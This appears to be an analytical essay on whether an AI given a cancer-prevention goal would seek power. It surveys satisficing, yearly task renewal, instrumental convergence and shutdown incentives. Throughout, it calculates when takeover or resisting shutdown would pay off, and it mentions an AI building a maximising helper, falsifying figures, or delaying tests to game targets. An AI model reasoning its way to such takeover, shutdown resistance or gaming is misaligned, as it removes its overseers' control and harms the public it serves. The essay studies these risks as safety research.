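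Suppose an AI values a year without cancer at 100 points, and taking over a country's hospitals would raise the chance of such a year from 99.99% to 99.999%. The expected gain is 0.009 points. If the AI also values leaving people in charge of their own hospitals, and would lose one point by taking over, it will leave the hospitals alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that extra aims often favor the same actions. An AI with ten aims that all benefit from more resources has ten reasons to acquire them. Many people wish chimpanzees well, but both species are endangered because people also want land and wood, and can take the forest without giving up anything they already have. A competing aim restrains an AI only if it counts against taking things from people and the AI can't get around it. Carlsmith points out that the classic argument for AI takeover assumes an AI so powerful that it has many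 easy ways to take control, including at least one that its scruples don't rule out.

### Good enough with 95% probability

Arbital's remedy is to change how the broomstick chooses plans. It defines a "task" as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible within a limited region of space, using limited time and effort. Filling the cauldron becomes a task if the broomstick accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. A plan with a 99.9% chance of success is then no better than one with a 95% chance, so the broomstick has no reason to add another bucket. Choosing an option that is good enough instead of the best one is called satisficing.

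The equivalent for cancer might be "find a plan with at least a 95% chance of keeping this county below ten new cases this year". An AI that had such a plan would have no use for more clinics.

A yearly standard that sounds strict can be loose over a longer period. With a 95% chance of success each year, a century would contain five failures on average, and the chance of none would be 0.6%. For a 99% chance of a century without failure, the yearly standard would have to be about 99.99%. An AI could still meet that standard with limited resources if the yearly risk of failure could fall to about 0.01%.

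"At least a 95% chance that nobody ever has cancer again" also looks like a satisficing rule, but it covers all future time, so no plan can meet it if the risk of cancer has a floor above zero. If the AI then does the best it can, it is maximising again, because a threshold limits how much an AI does only when the AI can reach it.

Arbital lists other gaps. The 95% rule permits flooding the workshop, since that also fills the cauldron, and it doesn't prevent the broomstick from destroying the world after 1 pm. Some part of the AI, such as a routine that saves memory, might also optimise without limit. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based designs*, an introduction to a continuing research project, proposes building agents that fulfil constraints rather than maximise any quantity. These constraints could cover side effects as well as results.

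Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that satisficing would last. *Can we just make it lazy?* states that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium", and *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* compares a satisficing AI to a lazy person who sees a chance to create a hard-working servant. The AI could get the job done by building a second AI that maximises, and the 95% rule does not forbid this.

The rule does have this gap, because a plan that creates a maximiser can pass the 95% test. Designers could try to close it by counting any helper AI's resources as part of the plan's own and limiting the total. Yudkowsky and Soares also predict more broadly that training would produce only a superficial fix, and that an AI able to cure cancer would not stay lazy as it changed itself. They base this on how earlier research has gone and on a view about which kinds of planning are simplest, but they offer no proof.

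### When next year's result is at stake

A goal that renews every year may give an AI a reason to leave other people's resources alone. Suppose an AI must make exactly ten million paperclips each year. It could seize the world's computers to recount this year's paperclips a few thousand more times, but people might resist and shut down the factory, and then there would be no paperclips next year. After enough recounts, successful resistance is more likely than a mistake in the count, so the AI does better not to seize the computers.

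How well this works for cancer depends on the numbers. Suppose an AI prevents cancer in some region with a hazard of 0.1% a year. Seizing far more resources would reduce the hazard to zero, but a failed attempt would end the programme for good. An AI that wants as many successful years as possible gains from the attempt only if

(1 − chance that the attempt fails) × (1 − hazard afterwards) > 1 − hazard now.

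With these figures, the attempt has to fail less than once in 1,000 times. The length of the future makes no difference, because it multiplies both sides equally. The table also shows the result for an AI that cares only about whether all of the next 1,000 years succeed.

| Chance that the attempt fails | Average number of successful years out of 1,000 | Chance that all 1,000 years succeed |
|---|---|---|
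| No attempt | 999 | 37% |
| 10% | 900 | 90% |
| 1% | 990 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 999.9 | 99.99% |

An AI that counts successful years should not attempt a takeover with a 1% chance of failing, since it would lose nine years on average. Carlsmith makes the same point about an AI with a single paperclip, which would find a takeover unattractive if there were even a 1% chance that people would shut it down and destroy the paperclip. But the risk of failure deters the AI less as it becomes harder to resist. At a 0.01% chance of failing, the attempt adds 0.9 successful years on average, which gives the AI a small reason to go ahead.

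Concern for future years restrains an AI that can tolerate an occasional bad year, but it makes an AI that wants an unbroken record more willing to gamble. Such an AI has only a 37% chance of success if it does nothing, so even an attempt with a 60% chance of failing would improve its prospects.

The argument is also weaker for cancer than for paperclips. Recounting can reduce the risk of a miscount almost to nothing, but wars and shortages could interrupt cancer prevention no matter how carefully the AI worked. If the hazard were 5% a year, the AI could accept nearly a 5% chance of failure. But prevention also depends on patients turning up. If the AI took the hospitals by force, fewer people might come for screening, much as falling trust has reduced measles vaccination, and the hazard might then be higher than before the seizure.

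This calculation gives the AI no reason to avoid safer ways of getting more resources. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett notes that an AI could sell its services and accumulate wealth lawfully. A cancer-prevention AI could also ask for a larger budget every year, since a refusal would leave it no worse off.

### What general claims about power-seeking establish

The idea that resources are useful for nearly any goal is part of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that it combines two claims that need separate support: that an AI would benefit from having resources, and that pursuing them would be rational. Most people could achieve more of their aims with a billion dollars, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail.

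Gallow then supposes that nobody knows anything about an AI's desires, so any possible desires are as likely as any others, and asks what a perfectly rational AI would tend to choose. Gallow shows mathematically that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and prefer choices that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, better technology or more resources.

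These results do not settle the case of cancer, because someone who gives an AI a maintenance goal knows a good deal about what the AI is supposed to aim for. The tendency to leave less to chance is still suggestive, since a maintenance goal can fail by chance after years of success. But a precaution as modest as a spare generator may be enough to leave less to chance.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims of increasing strength. Applied to cancer, they are:

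- More power would make it easier to keep cancer at zero.
- An AI with that goal would probably seek more power.
- It would seek so much that, if it succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He thinks the usual arguments support only weaker claims than a warning about catastrophe needs. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) applies this to mathematical results about AI agents. Some of them show that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown, which is much weaker than showing that they would take over the world. These results also assume almost nothing about how people design the agents.

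In the best-known example of a health goal going wrong, which Thorstad quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines an AI given the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It gives tumours to everyone alive so that it can test millions of compounds at once. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is evidence that language models understand what people mean by such an instruction, but it is weaker evidence about how an AI would act after years of running a large programme whose figures were getting worse.

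*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defends the stronger claim that very large amounts of power would serve many open-ended goals better than moderate amounts. Whether this holds for a maintenance goal depends on how quickly the returns diminish. On the exponential curve, extreme power would improve almost nothing beyond what a moderate budget achieves. On the slower curve, where the hazard falls in proportion to 1/(1 + *x*), much larger amounts would still make a noticeable difference.

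*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends a version of instrumental convergence but accepts that predicting takeover requires further assumptions about what the AI wants and what it would risk. It also notes that an AI might be averse to seeking power.

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, expect an AI with distant goals to want plans that survive surprises. They compare two travellers taking a bus to the airport, only one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. An AI would want similar backups, but it is much less clear that it would want control over resources that people need. Spare clinics, trained staff and good relations with the public can make a prevention programme more robust. Levinstein and Rushing still see a 25% chance that a very advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence, because taking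 control could be its best plan if people threatened its survival or competed with it for scarce materials.

### Goals that are cheap to satisfy

AI developers might avoid conflict with an AI by giving it what it wants, if doing so takes few resources. In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Mallen (2026) distinguishes cheaply satisfied preferences from ambitious ones. An AI that wants a high score on each task is like a person who wants to eat. A person can want food and still be a good neighbour, but almost anyone would steal if it were the only way to get food. Mallen therefore suggests that developers satisfy such preferences as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control.

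To decide how much to give, developers would look for a reward that the AI values as much as, say, a 99% chance of the cheap thing it wants most. An AI with only cheap preferences would then have no reason to seize control unless

chance of success > 0.99 × its confidence that the developers will keep their promise.

If the AI is 90% confident in the developers, a takeover would need better than an 89% chance of success. Mallen notes that the method can fail if the AI also has ambitious preferences, is very sure of winning, or doesn't trust the developers. Mallen also does not expect it to restrain AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

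A goal can need few resources and still be hard for developers to satisfy. Keeping cancer at zero might take a fixed amount of resources each year, but no company can guarantee what will happen in distant countries or in the next century, and Mallen counts preferences about such things as hard to satisfy. A preference for a good mark on this year's cancer programme is easy to satisfy, but an AI with only that preference might falsify the figures.

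*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes training AIs to value extra resources less the more they already have. Such an AI would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. It would also prefer a small, reliable payment to a risky rebellion. Forethought, the research organisation that published the proposal, says the payment could be as little as 10 cents a day. It accepts that this would not work for AIs that could rebel with near-certain success.

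### Why a modest AI might resist shutdown

An AI can need very few resources and still have a reason to keep running. Suppose an AI runs a county's cancer screening from a single server on a fixed budget. If someone switches it off in March and nobody takes over, no one receives an appointment for the rest of the year. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more generally that when a goal requires an AI to operate for some time, an earlier shutdown makes success less likely. This follows from the goal itself, without any assumption about random desires, so Gallow's criticism does not affect it. The paper concedes that the argument shows only the direction of the incentive, not its strength, so it doesn't predict what an AI will do.

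Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a way to estimate the strength. An AI earns one point for each year it operates and values each year at 99% of the year before. People have a 1% chance of shutting it down each year. If it cooperates, its expected total is

1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.3 points.

If it spends the first year taking control and can never be shut down afterwards, its total is

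0.99 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 99 points, minus the cost of the takeover.

The AI gains from a takeover as long as the takeover itself lowers its score by less than about 49 points. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it can fail, a failed attempt scores nothing, and there is no other downside, the AI could accept up to about a 49% chance of failure. In the earlier example, where the AI sought more resources to remove a 0.1% hazard, it could accept only a 0.1% chance of failure. On these figures, avoiding shutdown is a far stronger motive than gaining resources.

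The AI has this motive only if the work stops when it does. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself, so the survival of a particular machine may matter little to an AI as long as something with the same goal carries on. Levinstein and Rushing expect an AI to want the survival of itself "or some successor system with the same ends". Suppose that 99 times out of 100, people replace the AI with a successor that does the work equally well. The yearly chance that the work stops then falls from 1% to 0.01%, and cooperation is worth 99.02 points. That is slightly more than a takeover is worth, even one that is certain to succeed and loses no points along the way.

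To accept being replaced, the AI has to believe that a successor will come and will have the same aim. Regular handovers could give it evidence that one will come. But if officials decide that a few cases a year are acceptable and install a system that allows them, an AI devoted to zero cases loses its goal as well as its job. Bostrom considers keeping its goals an even more basic motive for an AI than survival. An AI whose goal was to do whatever prevention work its managers assigned this year would have no such objection to a change of policy.

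### Four wordings of the goal

The wording of a health goal affects how many resources an AI could use and how long it has reason to keep running. The table assumes the AI takes each instruction literally and has no other aims.

| Instruction | When is the work over? | What could more resources add? | Reason to avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a treatment | When the AI has a treatment that works | Speed, and more certainty that it works | Until then |
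| Keep incidence below a threshold this year, with at least 95% probability | On 31 December | Nothing, once the AI has a good enough plan | Until 31 December |
| Minimise cases for ever | Never | Fewer cases or less risk, by ever smaller amounts | Always, unless a successor takes over |
| Maximise the probability of never having a case | When the first case occurs | A better chance of an unbroken record | Until the first case, unless a successor takes over |

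Finding a treatment is a one-off goal, but it can still be dangerous. Russell's AI causes harm because it has to find the cure as quickly as possible, and using more test subjects speeds up the search. It might also go on testing a finished treatment, like the AI that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. A deadline and a standard of proof, such as success in two large trials, would remove much of its reason to do either.

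The goal of staying below the yearly threshold needs the words "with at least 95% probability". Without them, an AI that maximises its chance of staying below the threshold can always improve that chance a little with extra resources.

The endless goals of minimising cancer cases and maximising the chance of never having a case sound alike but can favour opposite plans. Suppose one plan would hold the world at 100 cases a year, while a second has a 50% chance of ending cancer for good and a 50% chance of leaving 10 million cases every year. An AI that minimises cases would choose the first plan, because the second would average 5 million a year. An AI that maximises the chance of never having a case would choose the second, because the first has practically no chance of achieving that.

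An AI that minimises cases can also keep what it has already achieved. If it protects someone from cancer until they die, that success remains even if people later shut the AI down. Thornley calls this "banking" progress and thinks that almost all goals allow it. The goal of an unbroken record is an exception, because one case in the year 3000 would mean failure regardless of what came before. An AI with that goal therefore has more reason to secure control over the distant future.

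After the first case, an AI that cares only about the record has nothing left to gain, and it might stop screening even though everyone else still needs protection. A hazard floor causes a similar problem. If the hazard never falls below some minimum, every plan has zero chance of lasting forever, so the AI has no reason to prefer one plan to another. If it thinks there is one chance in a million that enormous resources could remove the floor, it has reason to pursue those resources over any other plan, because no other plan has any chance.

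A world without people would have no cancer, so both endless instructions, read literally, favour it over a world with a single case. Killing everyone would also turn a maintenance goal into a job the AI could finish. Instructions therefore have to specify that people stay alive, healthy and free to refuse treatment. This does not by itself make the AI seek less, but it makes many of the ways it could get what it seeks count as failures.

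### Renewing the goal one year at a time

Instead of telling an AI to minimise cases of a disease forever, people could give it a new task each January and judge the result in December. An AI whose only goal was the current task would have no use for power after 31 December and no reason to resist being shut down on that date. By contrast, an AI with the goal of making ten million paperclips every year has a goal that covers all future years from the start.

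Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe a strict version of this idea in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who rewards it for good answers. It seeks reward only for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. It can't affect the outside world until the episode ends, when it has already received all the reward it can get, so outside power is useless to it. The design is a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run. Cohen and colleagues suggest that such an AI could propose groundbreaking research if it had enough data about cancer.

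An AI can search for a treatment in isolation, but it can't run a screening programme that way. A prevention AI has to book appointments, order supplies and deal with hospitals during the year, so it could also seize things that would improve that year's figures. The deadline removes only its reason to keep them afterwards. Weekly tasks would leave it less time to benefit from anything it seized, but would also shorten its planning even further.

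A short planning horizon is a serious drawback when the goal is to reduce cancer. An HPV vaccine given to a girl at 12 may prevent a tumour in her forties, but it has almost no effect on this year's cases. The same is true of persuading teenagers not to smoke. An AI that minimised this year's cases would neglect both and concentrate on people about to fall ill. It would also have reason to delay December's tests until January, so that the diagnoses counted towards the following year.

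People could directly reward work whose benefits are distant, for example by setting a target for the share of girls vaccinated. But an AI can meet a target without achieving the target's purpose, as India's smallpox vaccinators did when they filled their quotas by revaccinating the same schoolchildren. People could also judge each year's work by a forecast of future cases. The AI would then have a reason to influence the forecast, so someone else would have to make it.

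A longer task lets an AI plan further ahead, but it also lengthens the period in which the AI has reason to protect its position. An AI with a 30-year task would have good reason to vaccinate girls, but it would also have 30 years in which extra power could be useful and a shutdown could interrupt its work. People could keep the long-term plan themselves and give the AI one year of it at a time, as long as they decided how much each year's work should contribute to later years.

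People would then have to keep renewing the tasks. If they failed once every 50 years on average, that alone would add a hazard of about 2% a year, 20 times the 0.1% in the earlier example. Governments cut malaria programmes when the disease seemed to have gone, and a cancer programme with hardly any cases would be an obvious target for cuts. An AI with the goal of keeping cancer at zero for ever would have a reason to oppose the cut, but an AI whose task ended in December would not, so preventing it would be up to people.
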